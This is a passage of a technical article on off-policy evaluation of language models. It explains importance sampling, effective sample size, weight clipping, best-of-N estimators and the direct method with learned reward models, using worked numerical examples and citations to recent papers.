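# Off-policy evaluation of language model policies with learned reward models

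## The estimation problem and the data it starts from

Off-policy evaluation uses records of what happened under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. It developed in reinforcement learning and in applications such as online advertising and medicine, where trying a new rule on real people can cost money or do harm. In the typical case for language models, people have rated one model's responses, and a developer who has since built another model wants to know what average rating its responses would get.

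Off-policy evaluation is motivated mostly by the cost of human ratings. Developers usually collect new ratings after every round of training. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask whether ratings of one model's responses could be used to evaluate the next model. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) add that human annotation may not keep up, since models change quickly and the available labels are usually for an earlier model.

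Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, state the problem in a form that work on language models still uses. Given a context, a policy picks one of k actions and receives a reward for that action. The rewards for the other actions remain unknown. For example, an advertiser learns whether a visitor to a web page clicked on the advertisement displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. For a language model, the prompt is the context and the response is the action.

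### A language model as a policy

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y | x), the probability that the model answers the prompt x with exactly that text. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. These probabilities also depend on standing instructions and sampling settings, so changing either makes the same network a different policy.

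Treating the whole response as one action is a standard simplification. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same set-up in training, in which the prompt comes from a dataset, the complete response is a single action with a single reward, and the response does not affect the next prompt. The last condition does not hold in multi-turn conversations.

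The logging policy π0 is the model that produced the stored responses. The target policy π is the model whose average reward somebody wants to know. For each logged response there is a ground-truth label, a rating from whatever source the evaluation treats as correct. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give task success, human preference and click-through rate as examples. Raters disagree and users are fickle, so r(x, y) stands for the average label that a response y to a prompt x would receive. The value of a policy is then

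V(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from a fixed distribution of prompts and y drawn from π(· | x).

This formula is the average true reward over endless repetitions of drawing a prompt and having the policy answer it. When one model replaces another, only π changes. The distribution of prompts stays the same, and r depends only on the prompt and the response, so a given response to a prompt earns the same reward whichever model wrote it. This is a substantive assumption about the rating process, and not every objective satisfies it.

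### Why the average of the logs measures the old model

One prompt with three possible responses is enough to show the difficulty.

| Response | Probability under π0 | Probability under π | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

The two values follow directly:

V(π0) = 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.475

V(π) = 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.71

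The target policy is a good deal better because it gives the best response half the time. Suppose the developer takes the plain average of 1,000 logged ratings. Roughly 700 of the responses are A, 250 are B and 50 are C, so the average lands near 0.475. With a million logs, the average would be closer still to 0.475, while the target policy's true value is 0.71. The error arises because the logs contain A, B and C in different proportions than the target policy would produce, even though each rating is still valid for its response. Bhargava and colleagues show, for their version of the problem, that the plain average is an unbiased estimate when the feedback came from the policy under evaluation. Estimators for the off-policy case reweight the logged ratings, predict ratings for the target policy's responses, or do both.

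Bias is the difference between the average result an estimator would give if the data collection were repeated many times and the true value. Variance is the spread of its results around that average. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. For the plain average of 100 logs in the example, with raters who make no errors, the bias is 0.475 − 0.71 = −0.235 and the variance is about 0.00017, so the mean squared error is 0.0554. Squared bias accounts for 0.0552 of this, and collecting more logs reduces only the variance. According to Dudík and colleagues, older estimators that rely on a model of the reward tend to have a large bias, while those that reweight the logs tend to have a large variance.

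The difficulty of the problem depends on overlap, the extent to which the logging policy produces the kinds of responses that the target policy produces. Overlap is poor for response C, which makes up half of the target policy's output but only a twentieth of the logs. A log of 20 responses has a 36 percent chance of containing no C. If π0 gave C a probability of zero, no amount of logged data would reveal C's reward, and anyone estimating V(π) would have to guess it from A and B.

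The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far apart two policies are. It is the average, over the target policy's responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π0(y | x). It is zero when the policies agree and grows as the target policy moves towards responses that are rare in the logs. In the example it is about 0.96 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.72, so it is not a true distance. The KL divergence matters here partly because developers already control it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, as Lambert explains, to keep the trained model near its starting point. If that starting point is also the logging policy, a heavier penalty leaves more overlap for a later evaluation.

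### How a reward model is fitted

A reward model is a learned function that predicts the ground-truth label of a prompt and response. Developers commonly build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single number.

If the training data are ratings, fitting the reward model is ordinary regression. The developer adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the ratings, for instance by minimising the average squared difference. If the labels are "correct" or "incorrect", the model can instead learn to output a probability of correctness. In both cases the output is on the scale of the labels, so its average over the target policy's responses can be compared directly with V(π).

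Much human feedback, though, consists of choices between two responses, and the usual model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response a score and sets the probability that a judge prefers y1 to y2 at σ(score of y1 − score of y2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training minimises −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), averaged over the collected pairs. If the rewards in the example were Bradley–Terry scores, judges would prefer C to A with probability σ(0.5), about 62 percent.

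Scores of 10.4, 10.6 and 10.9 would predict the same choices, because only differences enter the formula. The average score of a policy's responses therefore has no fixed zero, and a developer cannot learn from a Bradley–Terry model alone that V(π) is 0.71. Shifting the scores, even by a different amount for each prompt, does not change the difference between two policies' averages, provided that both policies answer the same prompts. But that difference is in units of log-odds, and converting it into ratings requires some absolute labels.

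Bhargava and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing zero by estimating a different quantity. A policy produces a ranked list of K responses, a person reorders the list, and the reward is the probability that the policy's first response is also the person's favourite. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and has a plain meaning, and the case K = 2 reduces to Bradley–Terry. However, it measures how well a policy ranks its own responses as people would, rather than how good those responses are. Xiang and colleagues draw the same distinction between this work and their own, which concerns the quality of individual responses.

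It is unclear whether ratings or pairwise preferences produce better reward models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares them on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose responses have both. Regression models trained on the ratings did much better than models trained on the preferences, whereas earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. The pairwise data leaves out responses that annotators could not tell apart, which may explain part of the gap.

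A language model prompted to act as a judge is also a reward model, and it needs no fitting. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while judgements from a model have low noise and high bias. Swapping noise for bias is awkward when estimating a value, because averaging over many responses removes noise but not bias.

### Logs, fresh responses, or both

Dudík and colleagues assume historic data and "no ability to gather new data", so the new policy can't be run and its value must be estimated from the logs alone. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, point out that evaluators of language models usually work under different conditions. Anyone with access to the new model can have it answer ten thousand prompts in an afternoon, but they lack expert ratings of that many answers.

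Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by a frontier model costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 for a human comparison on a helpfulness task, a deliberately low figure derived from the reported costs of an earlier data collection. Generating a conversation with two candidate responses and having a model judge them 32 times cost $0.0102, so the human comparison is roughly 130 times as expensive. The smaller figure includes the judging, so generating the text alone costs even less.

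A developer can instead skip the old data and pay people to rate a sample of the new model's responses, which is often the right choice. In the three-response example, about 410 labels from error-free raters would be enough to estimate V(π) with a standard error of 0.01, and they would cost about $530 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. But real raters are noisy, and a developer may want to compare dozens of candidate models, each needing its own sample. Off-policy methods are worth the added complexity when labels on the new model's responses are missing or too few.

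What the evaluator can do then depends on the data in hand:

- Logs only. There are prompts, responses from π0 and their labels, but nothing from the new model beyond, at best, the probabilities it gives to the logged responses. Importance sampling belongs here.
- Fresh responses without labels. The new model has answered the prompts, and a reward model has to supply the ratings. This is the direct method.
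- Labelled logs together with fresh responses. Xiang and colleagues set up their problem this way, with a small labelled sample from π0 and a larger unlabelled one from π. Doubly robust estimators use both.

The problem is still off-policy when the evaluator has fresh responses from the new model. The evaluator fits or calibrates the reward model on labels of the old model's responses and then applies it to the new model's, so the mismatch between the two policies is now in the labels rather than the responses. Landesberg and Narayan make this point about all three of their evaluation modes, which correspond to the list above.

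The classical assumption also applies when the reward depends on what a response does in the world. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, built a language model that recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Generating a recommendation for a past patient is easy, but if the model recommends a different treatment from the one doctors gave, hospital records can't show how the patient would have fared on it. Agents that act through software raise a similar problem, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines the task as estimating an agent's expected reward without running the agent in the real environment.

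Many commercial models return a response without its probability, so an evaluator can sample from π, and perhaps from π0, but cannot compute either π(y | x) or π0(y | x). Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve a third party's in-car assistant using feedback it has collected from drivers. The manufacturer can generate as many responses as it likes, but it cannot calculate the ratio of the two probabilities, which standard importance sampling needs for every logged response.

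## Importance sampling: reweighting logged responses, and why long text defeats it

If an evaluator can compute both π(y | x) and π0(y | x) for every logged response, importance sampling can correct for the difference between the target policy and the logging policy without new ratings. It weights each response's rating by the ratio π(y | x)/π0(y | x). A rating counts double if the target policy would give that response twice as often as the logging policy did, and half if it would give it half as often.

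For n logged responses y_i to prompts x_i, with labels r_i, the estimate is

V_IS = (1/n) × Σ w_i r_i, where w_i = π(y_i | x_i) / π0(y_i | x_i).

The ratio w_i is the importance weight. The method needs no reward model and no responses from the new model.

### Why the estimate is unbiased, and on what conditions

Take one prompt x. Over endless repetitions of the logging policy answering it, the average of w × r is

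Σ π0(y | x) × [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)] × r(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y),

where both sums run over all possible responses. The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the target policy's average reward on that prompt, and averaging over prompts gives V(π). Noisy raters do not disturb the argument as long as their labels for a response average out to r(x, y). Putting 1 in place of every reward shows that the weights themselves average 1, so an evaluator can check them without any labels.

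The cancellation requires π0(y | x) to be above zero wherever π(y | x) is, a condition statisticians call support. Suppose the logging policy in the three-response example never gave C. As the developer collected more logs, the estimate would approach 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, the target policy's reward from A and B alone, instead of its full reward of 0.71. The average weight would approach 0.5, a sign that the logs are missing responses that the target policy gives half the time.

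Decoding settings can remove support, even though a raw language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability. Many systems sample only from the few most likely tokens at each step, which gives all other tokens a probability of zero. A system that always picks the most likely token produces only one response per prompt, so its logs can't be used to evaluate a policy that samples freely.

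The probabilities in the formula must also be the ones the logging policy actually used to draw its responses. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) describes training experiments that did not meet this requirement. The experiments varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens a model's probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above. The generation software recorded each token's probability before applying the temperature, so the weights did not reflect the change. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two candidate tokens become 0.988 and 0.012. If the model picks the likelier token 100 times in a row, the recorded probability of the text is too small by a factor of about 11,000.

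### The example with 100 logs

The weights in the three-response example are 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29 for A, 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2 for B and 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 for C. The expected estimate is 0.70 × 0.29 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.71, which matches the target policy's expected reward.

The estimate from a single log of 100 responses can be far from that. The log will contain about five Cs, each adding 10 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.09 to the estimate, and the standard error is about 0.19. The mean squared error, 0.037, is still lower than the plain average's 0.055, but with fewer than about 66 responses the plain average would have the lower error despite its bias.

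The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. As the log grows, ESS / n approaches 1 divided by the average squared weight. In the example, the average squared weight is 5.42, so the ESS is about 18 percent of n. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the name in *Stable Asynchrony*: if the weights are only weakly related to the quantity being averaged, the variance of the weighted average is roughly the variance of one observation divided by the ESS.

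But eighteen ratings of the target policy's own responses would give a standard error of about 0.05, and importance sampling gave 0.19. The figures differ because Huang and colleagues' approximation applies to a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, whereas the total weight in the plain estimator fluctuates. A log that happens to contain seven Cs has a total weight of about 119 instead of 100, which would inflate the estimate even if every response had the same reward.

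Self-normalised importance sampling removes that source of noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V_SN = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i.

With 100 logs, the self-normalised estimator has a standard error just under 0.05, in line with the effective sample size. Because it divides one random quantity by another, it also has a small bias, which is about −0.01 in the example and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest logged labels, whereas the plain estimate can fall outside that range. However, dividing by the total weight can hide a failure of support. If C never appeared in the logs, the self-normalised estimate would approach a plausible-looking 0.52, so an evaluator should check the average weight before dividing by it.

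### Token ratios multiply

So far each response has been a single action with a known probability. For real text, the evaluator feeds the stored response back through the model and reads off each token's probability. The response's probability is the product of these, so the importance weight is also a product:

w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T,

where ρ_t is the target policy's probability for token t divided by the logging policy's, and T is the number of tokens. Small differences compound. If the target policy gives each token of a response a probability just 1 percent higher, the weight is 1.6 after 50 tokens and 145 after 500. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, note that the variance of such a product grows exponentially with length.

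The growth rate depends on the KL divergence between the policies. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of T terms, so for long text it is natural to treat it as roughly normal. Let its variance be s². The weights must average 1 over the logs, which forces the mean of log w to be −s²/2 there. Over the target policy's responses the mean is +s²/2, and that mean is the KL divergence by definition. The average squared weight of a log-normal variable with these parameters is exp(s²), or exp(2 KL). Therefore

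ESS / n ≈ exp(−2 KL).

A second calculation does not assume a normal distribution. Fakoor and colleagues point out that the average square of a token's ratio is 1 plus the chi-square divergence between the two policies at that point in the text. If this divergence equals c at every position, the average squared weight is (1 + c)^T. When the policies differ only slightly, c is close to twice the KL divergence per token.

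The table applies the formula to different lengths. The unit of divergence is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

| KL per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 98% | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 nats | 82% | 14% | 0.005% | effectively 0 |
| 0.03 nats | 55% | 0.25% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, 5,000 logged responses of 500 tokens each have an effective sample size of 0.23. By this measure, a developer would learn more from rating a single new response. At 0.001 nats per token, the same log has an effective sample size of about 1,840. But at that rate a 5,000-token response, the length of a modest chain of reasoning, accumulates 5 nats, the same as a 500-token response at 0.01 nats per token.

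These figures are rough because the average squared weight depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable. In the three-response example, which involves no long text, the formula gives 15 percent, while the true value is 18 percent. For any pair of policies, though, ESS / n can't exceed exp(−KL). This is because the average squared weight over the logs equals the average weight over the target policy's responses, which is at least the exponential of the average log weight over those responses, and that average log weight is the KL divergence. At 5 nats, 5,000 logs therefore have an effective sample size of at most 34.

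### How many logs would be enough

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) showed that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples, provided the log weights stay reasonably close to their average. The estimate is unreliable with far fewer samples and has a small error with far more. A KL of 5 nats requires only about 150 samples, which seems inconsistent with an effective sample size of 0.23 from 5,000.

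The effective sample size reflects variance, while Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the typical size of the error. Most of the variance here comes from very rare responses with very large weights, and most logs won't contain any of them. The Chatterjee and Diaconis threshold is also less sharp when log weights are widely spread. At 5 nats the normal model gives them a standard deviation of 3.2, so a careful evaluator would want several thousand samples. In that model a typical logged response has a weight of 0.007, and the highest-weighted responses, about one in 1,300, together supply half of the total weight. A log of 5,000 would contain about four of these, and an estimate that depends so heavily on four ratings has limited value. At 0.03 nats a token, a 500-token response reaches 15 nats and the threshold is 3.3 million samples, so the difference between the two criteria no longer matters.

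Rare large weights also make the effective sample size hard to measure. Fakoor and colleagues warn that a finite batch can miss these weights, so its effective sample size can be much higher than the long-run value. In the 5-nat case, a typical log of 5,000 responses would give a measured effective sample size of around 20. A low measured value is therefore a sign of poor overlap, but poor overlap can also produce a high one.

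### Effective sample sizes in practice

Some of the best evidence on importance weights in practice comes from reinforcement learning. To save time, training software often generates responses with a slightly older copy of the model than the one it is updating, then corrects for the lag with importance weights computed the same way.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using responses generated up to 10 updates earlier. The effective sample size of the whole-response weights declined, then collapsed, after which the KL divergence spiked and accuracy fell sharply. They saw the same pattern in a smaller model on school mathematics with a lag of 12 updates. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) varied how many updates a trainer made from each batch of responses. The effective sample size dropped during training with 16 updates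 per batch and dropped further with 32. With 64, training diverged.

These policies are copies of one network a few small updates apart, and are closer to each other than most pairs of models a developer would want to compare. Training makes importance sampling harder in one respect, because the updates are designed to move the model towards responses with high rewards. Even so, a release that follows thousands of updates is unlikely to overlap more with its predecessor than these policies do with each other.

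Landesberg and Narayan measured importance weights between policies that differ in the ways deployed systems do, using logged responses from Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 chat prompts. When the target policy was Llama 3.1 405B, the effective sample size was 0.7 percent of the log, or about 35 responses. It was 0.6 percent when the target was the same 70B model with a different system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). Changing the system prompt therefore reduced overlap about as much as switching to a model nearly six times as large.

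### Cheaper weights and the bias each one buys

People who train language models rarely use raw whole-response weights. The simplest remedy an evaluator could borrow from them is clipping, also called truncation, which replaces every weight above a ceiling with the ceiling. Piché and colleagues clip at 5 and Huang and colleagues at 8. When rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, because it reduces the weights of responses that are much more likely under the target policy than under the logging policy.

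In the three-response example, a ceiling of 8 cuts C's weight by a fifth and introduces 0.09 of bias. The table shows the results for 100 logs and raters who make no errors.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the logs | −0.235 | 0.013 | 0.235 |
| Importance sampling | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Weights clipped at 8 | −0.090 | 0.153 | 0.178 |
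| Weights clipped at 5 | −0.225 | 0.096 | 0.245 |
| Self-normalised | −0.010 | 0.047 | 0.048 |

Mild clipping helps a little here, but capping the weights at 5 brings back nearly all the bias of the plain average. With more data, the unclipped weights become more accurate than the clipped ones, because the bias from clipping does not shrink. With 1,000 logged responses, the error is 0.10 with weights capped at 8 and 0.06 with no cap.

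Token-level weighting avoids the product of ratios by multiplying each token's contribution to an update by that token's ratio alone. Shen and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation to the whole-response weight. This approximation replaces the product with 1 plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1, and is accurate only when the deviations are small and few.

Multiplying the reward by a single token's ratio estimates the value of a hybrid policy that follows the target policy at that position and the logging policy everywhere else. The first-order approximation adds these one-token changes in value to the logging policy's value, so it misses any improvement that needs several tokens to change together. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The logging policy gets each one right with probability 0.1 and the target policy with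 probability 0.9, independently. Switching either token alone to the target policy raises the value from 0.01 to 0.09, so the first-order estimate is 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.17, while the true value of the target policy is 0.81.

An effective sample size computed from token ratios can be misleading for the same reason. Fakoor and colleagues note that theirs averages over tokens, so response length by itself does not lower it. If the policies diverge by 0.01 nats per token, the token-level effective sample size would be about 98 percent, while the effective sample size for whole 500-token responses would be 0.005 percent.

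A length-normalised weight is the T-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The training method Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses these weights. Shen and colleagues object that two responses with the same token statistics but different lengths then receive the same weight, although their true weights differ. The 50-token and 500-token responses above would both get 1.01 instead of 1.6 and 145. Taking the root reduces the variance by removing almost all of the correction, which makes the method nearly useless for estimating a value. If each response in the three-response example were 100 tokens long, the normalised weights would be 0.99, 1.00 and 1.02, and the self-normalised estimate would be 0.476, compared with 0.475 for the plain average of the logs.

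Shen and colleagues point out that replacing the weight w with any function φ(w) amounts to sampling from a different distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to π0(y | x) × φ(w). A self-normalised estimate with adjusted weights therefore converges to the value of a different policy. For instance, clipping the weights at 5 evaluates a policy that gives C a third of the time instead of half.

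Their own function for training is w^a × exp(b(1 − w)), which falls smoothly towards zero for very large weights. With the settings they use for responses that scored above average (a = 2, b = 3), training stayed stable even on very stale data. The same function would be a poor choice for evaluation. It gives response C, with its weight of 10, practically no influence, and the estimate in the example is 0.46, below even the plain average. Ignoring a surprising response during training only sacrifices some learning, but an evaluation has to count the responses with large weights because they distinguish the new model from the old.

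The effective sample size is a poor guide to whether an adjustment has worked, because any method that flattens the weights raises it. Constant weights give an effective sample size of 100 percent, but the resulting estimate is of the old model's value. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed their weights until the effective sample size rose from under 1 percent to over 80 percent, but the resulting estimates ranked their models no better than chance.

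### Probabilities that change between programs

The formulas also assume that the two probabilities are exact. Few logging systems store them, so evaluators usually recompute them later by feeding the stored text back through the model, which Landesberg and Narayan call teacher forcing. They tested it with a target policy identical to the logging policy except for its random seed. Every weight should have been exactly 1 and the effective sample size 100 percent, but the effective sample size they measured was 26 percent.

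The suggested causes include text that the software tokenizes differently the second time, services that return different numbers from call to call, and rounding errors that build up over a long sum. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, an error of only about 5 percent in each token's ratio would reduce the effective sample size of 500-token responses to 26 percent. But the measured weights had a much heavier tail than a normal model allows, which suggests that a small number of badly mismatched responses caused much of the reduction.

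Training systems show the same problem. Huang and colleagues find that the effective sample size can be below its maximum even when the generating and training copies of a model have the same parameters, because different software runs the two. They measure this baseline at the start of a run and compare later values with it. Differences in numerical precision can also cause a mismatch. Fakoor and colleagues generated responses with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones. Under a standard training method with a fixed limit on the ratios, an 8-billion-parameter model scored lower on five mathematics benchmarks by the 30th iteration than it had before training. This was a single run, but none of its responses came from an older version of the model, so the mismatch was numerical.

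A quantised model (one stored with less precise numbers) counts as a different policy from the original. If the quantised version generated the logged responses, the probabilities in the denominator should also come from that version. It is safest to store each token's probability when the model generates the response, after all sampling settings have taken effect. An evaluator with older logs can at least repeat Landesberg and Narayan's test, which scores the logging policy against itself. If the weights are far from 1, no comparison with another model will be sound.

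Some evaluators cannot get the probabilities they need. According to Landesberg and Narayan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models, and they found one host of open models that did so reliably. Even with that service, they had to drop 39 of 5,000 prompts, 11 because scoring failed for the logging policy and 28 because a target policy's probabilities were missing.

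### A floor under the standard error

Even exact probabilities would not make importance sampling reliable if the logs held too few of the relevant responses. Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower bound on the standard error that quantifies the effect of poor coverage.

Let the region be any set of prompt–response pairs. Let α be the probability that the target policy's response falls in the region, and β the probability that the logging policy's does. Raters can label the same response differently, so let σ be the smallest standard deviation of these labels for any one response in the region.

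1. The variance of weight × label has one part that comes from rater noise and another that comes from differences between responses. Both are at least zero, so dropping the second leaves a lower bound, the average of w² × (noise variance).
2. Ignoring all responses outside the region can only lower this further. Inside the region the noise variance is at least σ², so the bound becomes σ² times the average of w² counted over the region alone.
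3. A share β of the logs falls in the region, and their weights must add up to the target policy's share α, so they average α/β. The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. The average of w² over the region is therefore at least β × (α/β)² = α²/β. If the weights vary within the region, this grows by a factor of 1 + χ², where χ² is their variance after rescaling them to average 1.
4. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

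standard error ≥ σα / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²).

If the region is response C, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, and raters have a standard deviation of 0.3, the floor with 100 logs is 0.3 × 0.5 / √5 = 0.067. If the 100 rated responses came from the target policy instead, the noise in C's ratings would contribute only 0.021. The floor accounts only for rater noise, so the true standard error can be far above it. With raters who make no errors, the floor is zero, while the actual standard error in the example is 0.19.

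The proof also assumes exact weights. An estimator with clipped or flattened weights can go below the floor, but this introduces bias. The plain average, for instance, has a standard error of 0.033 with the same noisy raters. Landesberg and Narayan's claim that adjusting the weights can't overcome the limit is therefore right for unbiased estimates, but too strong if some bias is acceptable.

Applying the bound requires a region that contains most of the target policy's responses. The region is defined using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, averaged over the response. It contains every response whose average surprisal under the target policy is below the 90th percentile for the target policy's own responses. This sets α to 0.9, and β is the share of logged responses in the region.

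Average surprisal varies widely among short responses, so its distributions under the two policies overlap heavily. As responses get longer, the average stays closer to each policy's typical value, and the distributions overlap less. Landesberg and Narayan argue that β falls exponentially with length when tokens are drawn independently. They simulated this with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, exact weights and three sizes of shift between the policies. For the medium and large shifts, β fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, and the error of importance sampling grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The reward depended only on the first token, so longer responses did not make the task itself harder. The error of an estimate from fresh responses stayed near 0.01 throughout.

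On real text, β seems to be low but not exponentially small. On Landesberg and Narayan's chat prompts, it was 80 percent for the identical model and between 19 and 49 percent for the other three policies. With α = 0.9, the coverage term α/√β is between 1.3 and 2.1 for those three, but their standard errors were inflated 24 to 61 times. By the paper's formula, most of that inflation must come from the mismatch factor, the spread of the weights inside the region. The policy with the best coverage of the three, at 49 percent, had the largest inflation. Products of token ratios vary enormously even among responses that look typical of the target policy, so multiplying the ratios is probably a bigger obstacle than missing coverage as this test measures it.

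They recommend relying on logs only if β is at least 0.7. This is necessary but not sufficient. An old model that always chose its most likely tokens could produce text that also has low surprisal under the new model. All of its responses would then fall in the region, even though most of what the new model writes never appeared in the logs.

### Where reweighting works

Reweighting works when the total divergence over a response is small, either because the policies are nearly identical or because the outputs are short. A patch that shifts a model by 0.001 nats a token leaves a usable sample for 500-token answers, provided that the probabilities are accurate enough to resolve such a small difference. Outputs are short when a model answers with a single label or chooses among a few tools. Over three tokens, two policies that differ by 0.1 nats a token, a large gap compared with those in the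 earlier table, still leave an effective sample size of 55 percent. Landesberg and Narayan also list short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices between tools as cases where logs may be enough. However, the ratios also multiply across successive decisions, so a long hospital stay causes the same problem as a long text for the sepsis model of Pei and colleagues, which makes a new choice every four hours.

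Best-of-N sampling is a useful exception to the problem with long responses. This policy draws N responses from a base model, scores them with a fixed selector such as a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It is often much better than the base model. If the base model is also the logging policy π0, the importance weights can't exceed N, however long the responses are. The policy can return a response y only if at least one of the N draws is y, which has probability at most N × π0(y | x). Dividing by π0(y | x) gives a weight of at most N.

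If no two responses have the same score, the weight is N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the base model's responses to that prompt that score lower. The effective sample size is (2N − 1)/N² times the number of logged responses, and the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 16, these are 12 percent of the logged responses and 1.8 nats. Neither depends on response length.

An evaluator does not even need the response probabilities. Suppose the log holds M labelled base responses to the same prompt, with M at least N. Every subset of N responses is a fair run of best-of-N, so averaging the winner's label over all such subsets gives an unbiased estimate. There is no need to list the subsets. With the responses sorted from lowest to highest selector score and r_(i) the label of the i-th, the estimate is

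V_BoN = Σ [ C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N) ] × r_(i), for i from N to M,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the subsets in which response i wins. For M = 4 and N = 2, the four responses get weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If their labels in order of score are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.72.

Pass@k, a familiar measure in mathematics and programming tests, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It is a special case of best-of-k, with a perfect selector and labels of 0 or 1. Fakoor and colleagues compute it from 16 stored attempts per problem. If 2 of the 16 are correct, pass@4 is 1 − C(14, 4) / C(16, 4) = 0.45.

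Production logs usually have only one labelled response per prompt. The evaluator can draw N − 1 more responses from the base model and score them with the selector, without labelling them. The logged response's label gets a weight of N if that response has the highest score, and zero otherwise. The resulting estimate is unbiased because, by symmetry, each of the N responses is equally likely to be the labelled one. Drawing more than N − 1 extra responses and averaging over the possible comparisons reduces the variance. This method only requires generating text from the base model, which the car manufacturer in Schweisthal and colleagues' example can do.

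The selector must not be trained on the labels used in the estimate. Otherwise, responses rated too high by chance will also tend to get high scores from the selector, and the estimate will be too high. The approach also works only for policies that choose among the logging policy's responses. The importance weights for a model with newly trained parameters have no such limit.

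## The direct method: scoring the new model's responses with a reward model

The direct method takes responses from the new model and fills in their missing ratings with a reward model's predictions, so it needs no importance weights. Importance sampling works poorly for a newly trained model because it estimates the quality of that model's responses from the few logged responses that resemble them.

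### Two forms of the estimator

Let r̂(x, y) be the reward model's prediction for response y to prompt x. If the possible responses are few enough to list, the evaluator can sum over all of them for each of n prompts:

V_DM = (1/n) × Σ_i Σ_y π(y | x_i) r̂(x_i, y).

This suits a model that picks one of ten tools. Dudík and colleagues define the method for a policy that always takes the same action in a given context, so their inner sum has a single term. Free text has far too many possible responses to list. The evaluator then draws a response y_i′ from the target policy for each prompt and averages the scores:

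V_DM = (1/n) × Σ_i r̂(x_i, y_i′).

Both forms have the same expected value, but the second adds some sampling noise. Drawing several responses per prompt reduces that noise, but not the noise from having a limited set of prompts. Bhargava and colleagues see the method's strength as needing only samples from the target policy. The evaluator never has to compute a response's probability, so the method also works for commercial models whose providers don't disclose it.

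For a fixed reward model, the variance of the direct method's estimate depends only on how much the predicted rewards vary. Dudík and colleagues show that this variance has no term for the logging policy or for noise in the rewards. Longer responses therefore do not inflate it the way they inflate the variance of importance-weighted estimates.

### The bias is the reward model's average error

Over endless repetitions, the estimate averages E_π[r̂(x, y)], where E_π is the average over prompts and the target policy's responses. The true value is E_π[r(x, y)]. Subtracting one from the other gives

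bias = E_π[ r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) ].

For any fixed reward model, the bias of the direct method is exactly the reward model's average error on the new model's responses. If the reward model is 0.3 too high on half of the responses and 0.3 too low on the other half, the errors cancel and the estimate is right on average. If it is 0.02 too high on every response, the estimate is 0.02 too high on average, however many responses are scored.

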